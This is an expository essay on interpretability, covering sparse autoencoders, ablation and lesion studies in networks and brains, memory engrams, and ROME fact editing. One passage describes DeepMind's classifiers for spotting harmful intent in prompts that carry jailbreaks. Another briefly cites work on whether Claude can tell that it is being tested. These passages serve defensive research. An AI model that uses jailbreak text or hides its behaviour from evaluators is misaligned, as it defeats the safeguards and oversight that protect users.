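The best-known early demonstration is Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), in which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer transformer. One of the transformer's units responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, according to Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*. The autoencoder extracted more than 4,000 features, many of them interpretable, from a layer of 512 units.

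*Towards Monosemanticity* also reports that activating an entry changed the model's output. Activating one for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, made the model produce base64, and activating one for Arabic script made it produce Arabic. When the dictionary grew from 512 entries to over 131,000, entries split into families. The base64 entry became three, one of which responded mainly to digits.

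In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to study Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text. When they held this feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model brought the bridge into unrelated answers and, when asked about its physical form, replied that it was the bridge.

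The experiment shows that pushing the activations in this direction makes the model write about the bridge. But it used a value ten times the normal maximum, which never occurs in ordinary use, so it doesn't show that the model normally relies on this one direction to represent the bridge. The responses to pictures are more informative about this, because the autoencoder's training data contained no pictures.

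The method also works on image networks. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) re-examined the curve-detecting units that Olah and colleagues had studied and found entries for curves at angles that no single unit covered. One unit that responded to curves at two very different angles decomposed into an entry for each angle and a third that still responded to both. The third shrank when Gorton increased the penalty on activity. She calls the work a very early report, and it relies on selected examples. The entries for uncovered angles may also arise simply because neighbouring units respond to overlapping ranges of angles. A curve halfway between two units activates both, and a large dictionary can reduce its total activity by giving that combination its own entry.

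### Dictionaries of different sizes

Researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would list the network's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by asking whether dictionaries are complete and whether their entries are indivisible. They trained eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 entries, on one layer of GPT-2 Small.

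One test of completeness inserts entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If an entry adds new information, the reconstruction should improve. If it duplicates existing entries, the reconstruction should get worse, because the same information is counted twice. Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding such entries tended to improve the smallest dictionary's reconstruction. Each doubling in dictionary size continued to reduce the error, but by less each time, so the error doesn't indicate a natural size at which to stop.

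They then trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder columns of a large dictionary to see whether its entries were combinations of simpler ones. An entry for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the matching entry out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the entries of a smaller dictionary trained directly on the network, as expected from the "blue square" example.

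The decomposition explained only 55% of the variance in the columns, so the parts left much of each entry unexplained. A network could also have a real Einstein feature that points in a similar direction to "scientist" and "Germany" because the three often matter in the same texts. The case against completeness is stronger than the case against indivisible features. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a network has a single correct set of parts, and recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

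### Networks with random weights

Brito and Gerstner's objection to sparse coding in the cortex has a close parallel in language models. Text is itself sparse, since any particular word is absent from most sentences, so an autoencoder might recover features of the text that the network never learned to use.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained autoencoders on the original models and on versions with random weights. A language model then wrote an explanation for each of 100 entries per dictionary, and used the explanation to judge whether the tokens highlighted in a passage had really activated that entry.

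In the largest of these models, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. A control condition showed that the test does not give high scores to every input. When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, so that "cat" had no consistent representation, the scores fell almost to chance. Standard measures of reconstruction showed broadly the same pattern.

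A random transformer still receives the same vector each time a token appears, and its fixed weights scramble that vector in a consistent way. Its activations therefore contain rare, recurring components that a dictionary can pick out. Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models in how many different tokens activated each dictionary entry. In the trained models, entries in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while those in the random models still responded to only one or a few.

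They don't claim that the method finds nothing in trained models. The gap between trained and random networks was larger in the smaller Pythia models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear gap in their one-layer transformer. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga defends the method and thinks the result more likely shows that automatic explanation is still poor and will improve as AI systems write more specific descriptions. This is only partly convincing, because "responds to the word 'Tuesday'" can be an accurate description of an entry in a random network, and it would score just as highly if a better system wrote it. The test measures only whether an explanation is accurate, so researchers still have to check whether the network had to learn what the explanation describes.

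### Training the same dictionary again

Another way to separate the network's structure from what the autoencoder introduces is to train the autoencoder repeatedly and check which dictionary entries recur. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 entries on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random starting point. They counted an entry as recurring in another run if that run had an entry pointing in a similar direction (a cosine of at least 0.7).

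About 52% of entries recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. Removing some of the stable entries damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable entries are active less often. The unstable entries also tended to respond to superficial things such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation.

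Together, the unstable entries from one run spanned nearly the same region of activation space as those from another, so they were not simply noise. This can happen, for example, when activations fill three dimensions evenly. One run may produce three perpendicular directions as its entries, while another produces a rotated set in which one direction lies equally close to all three of the first. That direction's cosine with each of them is $1/\sqrt3$, or 0.58, so it counts as a new entry even though the two sets span the same space.

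Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and autoencoders recovered them almost perfectly in every run. The other 20 lay in one plane, and the corresponding entries recurred only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the explanation can work, but not that it accounts for every unstable entry in a real model.

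More training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%. An autoencoder with the simple penalty $\lambda\sum f_i$ was much more stable, with 0.3% unstable and 81% stable, but it explained 83% of the variance in the activations instead of 89%. The percentages also depend on the definition of a match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires the encoder and decoder both to match and to pair the same entries.

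When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable entries fell sharply, although many entries still had convincing explanations. Measuring stability therefore reveals something that explanation scores miss. However, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that a dictionary can function well without reproducible entries.

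Even a perfectly stable entry could be wrong all 96 times, as "blue square" might be. Checking for such mistakes requires data with known features, and the results on artificial data vary widely. Olshausen and Field recovered the components of their artificial images, and Heap and colleagues recovered known features almost perfectly with a well-chosen penalty on activity. But Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features in their artificial data. Nobody knows which of these data sets most resembles a language model's activations.

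### DeepMind's negative results

A dictionary might still be useful even if it doesn't list the network's true parts. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of this idea. They wanted to detect when a user intended harm, including in prompts with jailbreaks (text added to get around a model's safeguards). They hoped that a classifier using only a few dictionary entries would not rely on accidental patterns in the training examples and would work better on new jailbreaks.

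| Input to the classifier | On familiar kinds of prompt | On new data sets and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | nearly perfect | nearly perfect |
| One dictionary entry | could not fit the training examples | much worse |
| About 20 dictionary entries | good | distinctly worse |

Training the dictionary further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A classifier using the autoencoder's full reconstruction also did worse on new prompts than one using the original activations, so the autoencoder had discarded relevant information. In the 2025 benchmark, dictionary entries were likewise generally worse than single units for locating a variable.

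Smith and colleagues note that the failure has more than one possible explanation. The autoencoder may have missed a concept that the model has, or the model may have no basic concept of harmful intent. In the second case, the autoencoder could be working as intended while the classifier combines many smaller clues. They decided to make research on the method a lower priority, partly because other teams had reported disappointing results on related tasks, but predicted that it would still help investigate puzzling behaviour.

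In the same project, dictionary entries helped the researchers notice and remove accidental differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. Probably the best argument for the method is that a dictionary can reveal something nobody thought to label, whereas an ordinary classifier needs labelled examples of whatever it is meant to find. However, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results with simple alternatives, including for finding accidental patterns and poor-quality data.

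By the end of the year, the DeepMind team had moved away from trying to understand models completely and towards methods it could test on practical tasks. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites work at Anthropic on whether Claude can tell that it is being tested, in which adding a direction to the activations was more effective than more complex methods.

### Back to recordings from brains

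Neuroscientists have also applied sparse autoencoders to neurons. As in the prefrontal recordings, the difficulty is that a single neuron may respond to several things at once. Dopamine neurons, for example, respond both to how valuable a stimulus is and to how much it stands out (its salience). Averaging over many trials mixes the two responses.

Ba describes a method called DUNL that separates such responses on single trials. It treats a neuron's expected activity as a sum of a few characteristic responses, each of which can begin at different times and with different strengths:

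$$y(t) \approx \sum_k \sum_j a_{kj}\, h_k(t - t_{kj})$$

Here $h_k$ is the shape of the $k$-th kind of response, and $a_{kj}$ and $t_{kj}$ are the strength and time of its $j$-th occurrence. The shapes correspond to Olshausen and Field's templates and the strengths to their coefficients. The code is sparse in time because each kind of response begins at only a few moments. Suppose a dopamine neuron responds to any sudden sound with a burst of about the same size, then gives a second response that grows with the expected reward. The method can assign each response its own shape and measure both on every trial.

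Ba and collaborators used sparse coding to split dopamine responses into parts for value and salience. They also applied it to neurons in the thalamus during whisker stimulation and to responses to pulses of odour in the olfactory cortex. In these experiments, the researcher often controls the size of a reward or the timing of a stimulus, and so can check whether a component varies with it. This check is harder when animals behave freely in natural settings, where Ba and collaborators are now applying sparse autoencoders. A person still has to label the components, and Ba asks whether they are the true ones. Refitting the model from different starting points, as Gerasimov and colleagues did with GPT-2, would at least show which components depend on the starting point, without further recordings from the animal.

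## What damage shows: lesions in animals and ablations in networks

Recordings, decoders and dictionaries of features describe a system's activity, but they don't show that an animal or a network needs it. The oldest way to find out is to remove a part and see what fails. In 1861 Paul Broca linked the loss of speech to damage in the left frontal lobe. According to *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026), mapping lesions to symptoms has been the gold standard for causal claims about brain and behaviour ever since. Lesions and ablations, their counterpart in networks, can mislead a researcher who infers a part's function from the deficit.

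### Lashley's rats

Karl Lashley, an American psychologist, spent about three decades looking for the place where the brain stores a learned habit. In experiments described in *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence* (1929), he burned away parts of the cerebral cortex in rats before or after they learned a maze, and counted their errors. The lesions differed in position and ranged from a small patch to well over half of the cortex. He later examined each brain to measure how much cortex was missing.

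Karl Lashley's hardest maze had eight blind alleys. Rats with small lesions learned it nearly as well as intact rats, but those missing a large part of the cortex made many times more errors. The position of the damage made little difference. On simpler mazes, large lesions did less harm.

Lashley concluded that performance on a complex task depends on how much cortex is left, a principle he called mass action. He also concluded that the parts of a region can stand in for one another, which he called equipotentiality. He didn't think these principles held for everything, since rats without a visual cortex could no longer tell patterns apart. *In Search of the Engram* (1950), his review of this work, adds that cuts through the cortex, meant to sever the connections between areas, had barely disturbed maze habits.

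Walter Hunter, another American psychologist, objected in 1930 that a rat uses many senses in a maze. Suppose sight, smell, touch and the sense of its own movements each occupy a quarter of the cortex. Suppose also that destroying any one of these areas adds 20 errors, and destroying any two adds 40. Errors would then increase with the amount of damage, regardless of its location, as Lashley found, even though each sense has its own area. A total count of errors can't distinguish this arrangement from mass action.

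Lashley answered Hunter by blinding rats, training them in a maze, and then removing their visual cortex. The rats lost the maze habit even though they had learned it without sight, so the visual cortex must contribute something besides sight. This rules out the simplest version of Hunter's account, but the region might still have some other specific function, such as keeping track of position.

### Double dissociation

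A stronger lesion study uses at least two tasks and two kinds of damage. Suppose patients with damage to area A read 40% of words correctly and get 90% of sums right. Reading and arithmetic might depend on different parts of the brain, or reading might be harder, so any damage affects it first. Now suppose patients with damage to area B read 90% of the words correctly but get only 40% of the sums right. Difficulty alone can't explain both results. The neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber named this pattern a double dissociation in the 1950s.

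The pattern shows that each task needs something that the other mostly doesn't need. It doesn't show that area A is a reading centre, or even that the system has separate modules for the two tasks. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995), David Plaut damaged a network that had learned to derive meanings from written words. Although no part of the network was specific to abstract or concrete words, damage to one set of connections impaired its performance more on abstract words, and damage to another impaired it more on concrete words.

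### Deleting selective units from image networks

The best-known ablation study of selectivity in networks scored its lesions much as Lashley did, with one overall number. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether the units that respond most selectively to one class of image are also the ones a network most needs. They measured selectivity with an index adapted from neuroscience:

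$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's highest average activation for any single class, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average activation across all other classes. A unit that averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.8, and a unit that responds only to cats scores 1.

Researchers set units to zero one at a time and measured how much the network's error rose on new images. In a network trained on handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity had almost no relation to the damage (a rank correlation of 0.095). In a network trained on small photographs, more selective units tended to matter less (−0.428). Most of this effect came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. In a much larger network trained on ImageNet, deleting selective units again did no more harm than deleting others.

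Morcos and colleagues also compared networks that generalise well with networks that don't. Networks trained on shuffled labels, which they could only memorise, failed after losing fewer units. Among 200 networks with the same design, trained on the same photographs, the five that generalised best tolerated deletion better than the five that generalised worst. The researchers suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that focusing on them when studying a network could mislead. They limited these suggestions to selectivity for classes. A unit that responds to wheels would score low on their index if wheels appear in many classes, and they hadn't tested selectivity for such features.

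Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied by measuring accuracy on each class separately. In one network that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place, they found a unit that responded to beds. Deleting it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Overall accuracy changed little because a 23-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers the average by just 0.06 points.

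Other units showed a pattern similar to the bed unit's. Deleting a unit that responded to waterfalls cut accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points and also hurt accuracy on fountains and hot springs. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, deleting the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over ten points. Deleting the five most important units for a class lowered accuracy on it by about 28 points on average and deleting ten lowered it by over 40, while deleting random units made almost no difference. A unit's selectivity predicted the loss in the worst-hit class fairly well, although it predicted the loss in overall accuracy poorly.

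With 365 classes, the worst-hit class will show some loss by chance, so this measure slightly overstates every unit's importance. But chance wouldn't explain why removing a unit that responds to beds does the most harm to accuracy on bedrooms. Zhou and colleagues confirmed the original finding about overall accuracy and differ from the earlier paper mainly on what it implies. Their reply resembles Hunter's to Lashley, because in both cases a total score hid specific losses.

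*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites a study in which deleting class-selective units reduced performance on particular classes, though not always the class the unit preferred, and improved it on others enough to leave overall performance unchanged. The paper also points out that ablation can show only whether a trained network uses its selective units, not whether it had to develop them during training.

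More recent networks do show dissociations between categories. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, report that lesioning the units selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words produced a distinct, selective deficit in each case. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes a model whose units lie on a simulated sheet and form clusters with similar preferences. The model's ability to identify faces depended on the face cluster and not on the clusters for bodies, scenes or objects.

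### A neuroscientist's test for language units

Neuroscientists find a person's language areas with a localiser, a short test in a brain scanner. The person reads sentences and then strings of non-words, and the areas that respond more to the sentences count as the language network. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) applied the same test to language models, using 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words. It ranked units by how reliably they responded more to the sentences.

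AlKhamissi and colleagues count each number in the residual stream after each layer as a unit. An 8-billion-weight Llama model has 32 layers with 4,096 units each, or 131,072 in total, so the top 1% is about 1,300. When they set the top 1% in Mistral-7B to zero, the model continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating "fool". When they zeroed the same number of random units instead, it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog". Across ten models, zeroing even the top 0.125% caused a large drop in scores on tests of grammar and comprehension, while zeroing as many random units had very little effect.

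They also used localisers for demanding reasoning and for understanding other people's minds, but these worked much less well. Deleting the reasoning units had a specific effect in only three of the ten models, and deleting the social units had one in four.

The language result is striking, but it matches only part of the evidence neuroscientists have from people. Patients with damage confined to the language areas lose much of their language but mostly keep arithmetic, reasoning and an understanding of other minds. That comparison is difficult to make in a language model, because a model reduced to writing "fool" can't write the answer to an arithmetic problem either. A drop on language tests therefore can't by itself separate a language deficit from a general breakdown.

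A localiser can also give a brain area and a set of units the same label when they have little else in common. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, found units selective for faces, bodies and scenes in 36 trained image networks, then compared responses to 515 natural images. The main face area responded almost identically in all eight people, with a typical noise-corrected correlation of 0.98. The correlation for the face units in the best network was 0.32 lower.

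Researchers often predict activity in a brain area from a weighted combination of a network's units. Dipani and Ratan Murty also ran a lesion test, in which they removed all the selective units before fitting such predictions. They found that the predictions didn't need the selective units, and that those units weren't enough on their own either. This tests how much the units matter for predicting brain activity, so the network may still rely on its face units to recognise faces, as the model with the simulated sheet did.

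### When other parts compensate

A part can be very important even if removing it causes no deficit. Suppose a model needs a score of 4 to give the right answer, and part A normally supplies all of it. Part B comes later, receives A's output, and adds whatever is missing, so if A is removed, B supplies the full 4 and the answer is still right.

| Deleted | A adds | B adds | Score for the right answer |
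|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An experimenter who deletes one part at a time will conclude that neither part matters. The mistake about A is more surprising, because A alone produces the answer in the intact model. A's direct effect is the amount A itself adds to the answer, which is 4 in this case. Its total effect is the change in the score when the experimenter deletes A and lets the later parts respond, which is 0.

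In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured the total and direct effects of layers in a 7-billion-weight language model from Google DeepMind. They used prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model can complete with "baseball". To ablate a layer, they replaced its output with the output it produced on other prompts. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, because removing a layer should also deprive later layers of input they use.

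In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute much more to the right answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Many later feed-forward layers, which normally lowered the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues call this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads, though they note that it was incomplete on average.

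There is no obvious reason why the model's training would have produced backups. Some training methods switch off random parts of a network at each step, which rewards it for having spares, but this model was trained without such methods. The response of the feed-forward layers suggests a more ordinary explanation for part of the effect. If those layers suppress the leading answer in proportion to its strength, they will suppress it less whenever something weakens it, even if no part of the network specializes in repairing damage. McGrath and colleagues also couldn't tell whether layer 20 replaced only layer 18's direct contribution to the answer or also the information layer 18 would have given to other layers.

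Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied the ablation of individual attention heads. According to Hu and colleagues' summary of the result, later components partly compensate for the loss, by an amount that varies from one input to another. A ranking of heads by the damage their deletion causes therefore partly reflects how well the rest of the model compensated on the chosen prompts.

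Compensation in a model also differs from a patient's recovery after a stroke, because the model's weights don't change and the adjustment happens in the same forward pass as the damage.

### When damage spreads

The opposite error is to credit a part with a function that something else performs. A zebra finch learns a single song and repeats it very precisely. Otchy and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, studied Nif, a brain region that sends signals to HVC, which controls the song. When they briefly silenced Nif, the song deteriorated at once, which suggests that Nif helps to produce it. But when they destroyed Nif, the song recovered within days.

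Otchy and colleagues traced the discrepancy to HVC. The sudden loss of input from Nif disrupted HVC's activity, which recovered along with the song. Most likely, HVC can control the song without Nif but needs time to adjust to its absence. They found a similar contrast in rats. Briefly inactivating the motor cortex severely disrupted a learned movement, but rats recover that movement after permanently losing the same area.

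Reversible silencing seems cleaner than a permanent lesion because the animal has no time to reorganise, but its other circuits also have no time to settle. Ablation in a network is more like silencing than a permanent lesion, because the experimenter tests the model immediately and the later layers receive activations unlike any they received in training.

The most extreme case in a language model comes from Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024). In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, they set one particular weight out of Llama-7B's about 7 billion to zero, and the model began to write gibberish. The table gives the model's average accuracy on seven tests and its perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token.

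| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| none | 70.1 | 5.7 |
| one weight removed | 35.1 | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other very large weights removed | 69.2 | 6.1 |
| one weight removed, its main activation restored | 50.1 | 721 |

The weight is in an early feed-forward layer, where it multiplies an already large input, producing an enormous activation. The residual stream carries this activation through the rest of the model at the same position and size, regardless of the prompt. Without the weight, the model's predictions shift towards very common words and punctuation. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with 81% probability, while the damaged model's top prediction is "the", at only 9%.

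This weight more plausibly sets a scale for everything else than stores the fact that winter is cold or holds the model's language. Qiu proposes in *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models* that such outliers work together with normalisation, which divides a vector by its typical size, here its root mean square, before the next layer uses it. Suppose 4,095 of the numbers in a stream have a size of about 1 and the remaining one is 640. The root mean square is then about 10, so normalisation shrinks the ordinary numbers to a tenth of their size. If the outlier disappears, the divisor falls to about 1 and the next layer receives ordinary inputs ten times larger than those it was trained on.

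Such weights may not exist in every model. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms that they are critical in two OLMo models, but finds that selecting weights by size alone doesn't reliably identify them in other models. Yu and colleagues had instead looked for sudden spikes in activation, and had already noted that the critical weight isn't the largest. The later result therefore casts doubt on searching by size more than on their original finding.

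*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) also objects that the localiser may have picked out outliers as language units, and that deleting outliers would wreck a model whether or not they had anything to do with language. The random controls are a limited check on this because, about 96% of the time, a random deletion of 0.125% of the units would miss even an outlier that appears in 30 successive layers.

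Two changes to the experiment would help to settle the matter. The control units could match the language units in typical activation as well as in number. The experimenter could also replace each activation with its average instead of zero, which would leave a nearly constant outlier almost untouched and still remove what a language unit conveys about the particular sentence. (Averages aren't always gentler. In the image networks that Morcos and colleagues studied, replacing activations with their averages did more harm than setting them to zero.)

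### Necessity and role

When an ablation changes a model's behaviour, it shows that the part was necessary in a restricted sense. The rest of the model, as it stood, couldn't produce the normal behaviour on those inputs with that replacement value in place. If the behaviour doesn't change, the rest of the model can produce it without the part, but the part may still have been solely responsible for it before the ablation. Ablating parts in combination can reveal a backup, but there are far too many combinations to test them all, so the researcher needs some idea of which parts might substitute for each other.

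A lasting deficit after a brain lesion mostly reflects what the surviving brain couldn't replace, because the patient has had time to recover. According to *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, the location of a stroke can predict over 60% of the variation in how severe long-term language problems are. The closest equivalent in a network would be to train the damaged model for a while before testing it. If it recovered almost at once, the missing part had probably done little that the others couldn't do, but longer training might rebuild the function elsewhere.

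The size of a deficit reveals little about a part's role. Removing Llama's critical weight does far more damage than removing the bed unit, yet the bed unit's role is much clearer, because the classes that suffer are the ones in which beds matter. A part's role becomes clearer still when an experimenter can predict which intermediate steps will change and then restore them. Yu and colleagues did this when they removed the critical weight but restored its enormous activation. This recovered about 42% of the lost average accuracy, so the activation carries a large part of the weight's influence but not all of it.

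Activating a part artificially provides evidence that deletion can't. In the model with the simulated sheet, suppressing the face units impaired face recognition, but many kinds of disruption could do that. Pushing 15% of those units towards their response to faces made the model report a face in nearly every image, whatever it contained. General damage would be unlikely to produce that error, so the later stages of the model must use activity in those units as a signal that a face is present.

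## Where a memory is stored: engram cells and facts in language models

Neuroscientists call the lasting physical trace of a memory an engram. Lashley never found one by removing tissue from rats' brains. Another test is to stimulate specific cells, which should bring back a memory if those cells store it.

*Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* (Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu, 2014) requires three kinds of evidence before calling cells the basis of a memory. The cells' activity should accompany the memory, blocking them should impair recall, and activating them artificially should produce it. Before 2012, researchers had the first two kinds for small groups of cells in the amygdala, a region important for fear. The third was harder to get because researchers had to distinguish the cells involved in one memory from neighbours that look just like them.

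### Making one memory sensitive to light

In *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012) did this in mice. They chose the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus where any one environment activates only about 2–4% of the main cells and different environments activate different cells.

The method relies on c-fos, a gene that neurons switch on soon after being active. The mice carried an extra gene that produced a trigger protein whenever c-fos came on. A virus injected into the dentate gyrus carried the gene for channelrhodopsin-2, a channel that makes a neuron fire under blue light. The trigger protein switches this gene on unless the drug doxycycline blocks it. The experimenters put doxycycline in the mice's food and removed it when they wanted active cells to become sensitive to light.

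1. For five days, mice on the drug spent time in box A while an optical fibre delivered light to the dentate gyrus. They hardly froze (mice stand still when afraid).
2. The experimenters took them off the drug for two days, then put them in box B, where they heard a tone and received electric shocks to the feet. Cells active in this period became sensitive to light.
3. Back on the drug, the mice returned to box A for five days of tests, in which three-minute periods with and without light alternated.

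Nothing bad had ever happened to the mice in box A, but they now froze much more when the light was on.

| Group | Freezing with the light on |
|---|---|
| Main experiment, one side of the brain | about 15% |
| One day off the drug before training instead of two | about 25% |
| Both sides of the brain | about 35% |
| Same training without shocks | no increase |
| Cells labelled with a fluorescent marker but no light channel | no increase |
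| Cells labelled in box C, shocks in box B | no significant increase |

The groups that didn't freeze help rule out other explanations for the freezing. The mice that received no shocks had about as many labelled cells, so exciting that many dentate cells isn't enough to cause fear. The fluorescent-marker group shows that the light alone wasn't responsible. The box C group did have a fear memory, but the light activated cells linked to a different place.

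A mouse put back in the box where it received shocks typically freezes about 60% of the time, so even the best light-driven recall was weaker than natural recall. One reason may be that taking the mice off the drug for two days also labelled cells unrelated to the shocks.

Liu and colleagues think that the dentate cells represent the place and the amygdala links it to the shock. *CREB and neuronal selection for memory trace* describes a similar possibility, in which the stimulated cells activate amygdala cells that store the association. In that case, the light reactivates the mouse's memory of box B, and the fear comes from the amygdala.

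They also say that the dentate cells may be sufficient for recall without being necessary, since other parts of the hippocampus receive their own input and might activate the amygdala independently. Xu Liu went further in a trade-press interview, *Light activates ingrained fear memories*, saying that "memories really do reside in very specific brain cells". The experiment doesn't establish this, though there is later evidence that the dentate cells contribute to natural recall. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, a 2026 review, lists a study in which silencing them during recall reduced the mice's fear.

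### Recall from other parts of the brain

If only the dentate gyrus held the memory, stimulating cells elsewhere shouldn't bring it back. To test this, Roy, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed*, first counted active cells in 247 regions of the mouse brain. They ranked the regions by an index that is high when learning activates many more cells than sitting in the home cage does, and recall activates about as many as learning. By this measure, 117 regions were likely to hold part of the memory. In a second experiment, they checked whether the same cells were active in both learning and recall, and found more overlap than expected by chance in 88 regions. The two analyses agreed on about 60% of the regions.

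They then used light to stimulate cells in 12 regions. Stimulating CA1 (another part of the hippocampus), the amygdala, and seven regions that nobody had previously shown to hold this kind of memory, including parts of the thalamus, hypothalamus and cortex, produced freezing. Stimulating two sensory areas of the cortex and one part of the thalamus did not. CA1 cells produced recall at 4 light pulses a second but not at 20, so a failure at one rate is weak evidence that a region has no part in the memory.

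Roy and colleagues also used a drug to activate labelled cells in several regions at once. Activating CA1 and the amygdala together produced more freezing than activating CA1 alone, and adding a region of the thalamus raised freezing to about the natural level. Adding a fourth region had no further effect. These results are roughly what we would expect if natural recall draws on cells in many regions and using light to activate those in any one region starts only part of the process.

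Freezing is a crude measure of memory, though. One of the seven regions, the periaqueductal gray, can directly cause freezing. Roy and colleagues checked that activating randomly labelled cells there had no effect, but the cells active during training may include the ones that made the mouse freeze. Activating those cells with light would make the mouse freeze whether or not they stored a memory. This is probably less of a problem for the cortex and thalamus.

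### Tracing a fact through a language model

Researchers have run similar experiments on facts in language models. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) began with a method called causal tracing. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle", the method runs the model three times.

In the first run, the experimenters save every activation. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" at the input, so the model no longer knows which building the prompt is about. In the third, they add the same noise but restore one activation, at one token and one layer, to its value from the first run. The effect of that activation is

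$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{noise, one activation restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{noise}}(\text{Seattle})$$

For one prompt about the Space Needle, the probability of "Seattle" was 92.3% without noise and 0.1% with it. If restoring one activation raised the probability to 40.1%, that activation's effect would be 40 percentage points.

Meng and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 points, and restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. They had expected large effects in late layers at the end of the prompt, just before the answer, but the effect at the subject's name was new. Feed-forward layers contributed much more to this effect than attention did (peaks of 6.6 and 1.6 points).

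The residual stream carries what every earlier layer has added, so restoring a vector there shows that the information has arrived by that point but not which weights supplied it. To narrow down the weights, Meng and colleagues restored the vector again while holding the feed-forward layers at their noisy values. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers then had no effect, but restoring one in higher layers worked almost as well as before. They proposed that middle feed-forward layers take in a subject and output facts about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold any fact.

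### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

If this is right, changing the weights of one middle feed-forward layer should change a fact. Meng and colleagues built a method to do this, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the layer's second weight matrix, $W$, as a memory that maps keys to values. A key is the pattern of unit activations at the end of the subject's name, and its value is the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream.

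A version with two numbers shows the idea. Suppose the first number in a value stands for Seattle and the second for Paris. The key for the Space Needle is (1, 0), the key for another Seattle landmark is (0, 1), and the original matrix gives (1, 0), meaning Seattle, for both. The aim is to make the Space Needle give (0, 1). ROME computes the difference between the value it wants and the current one, here (−1, 1), and adds it to the matrix only along the Space Needle's key:

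$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\hat W=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

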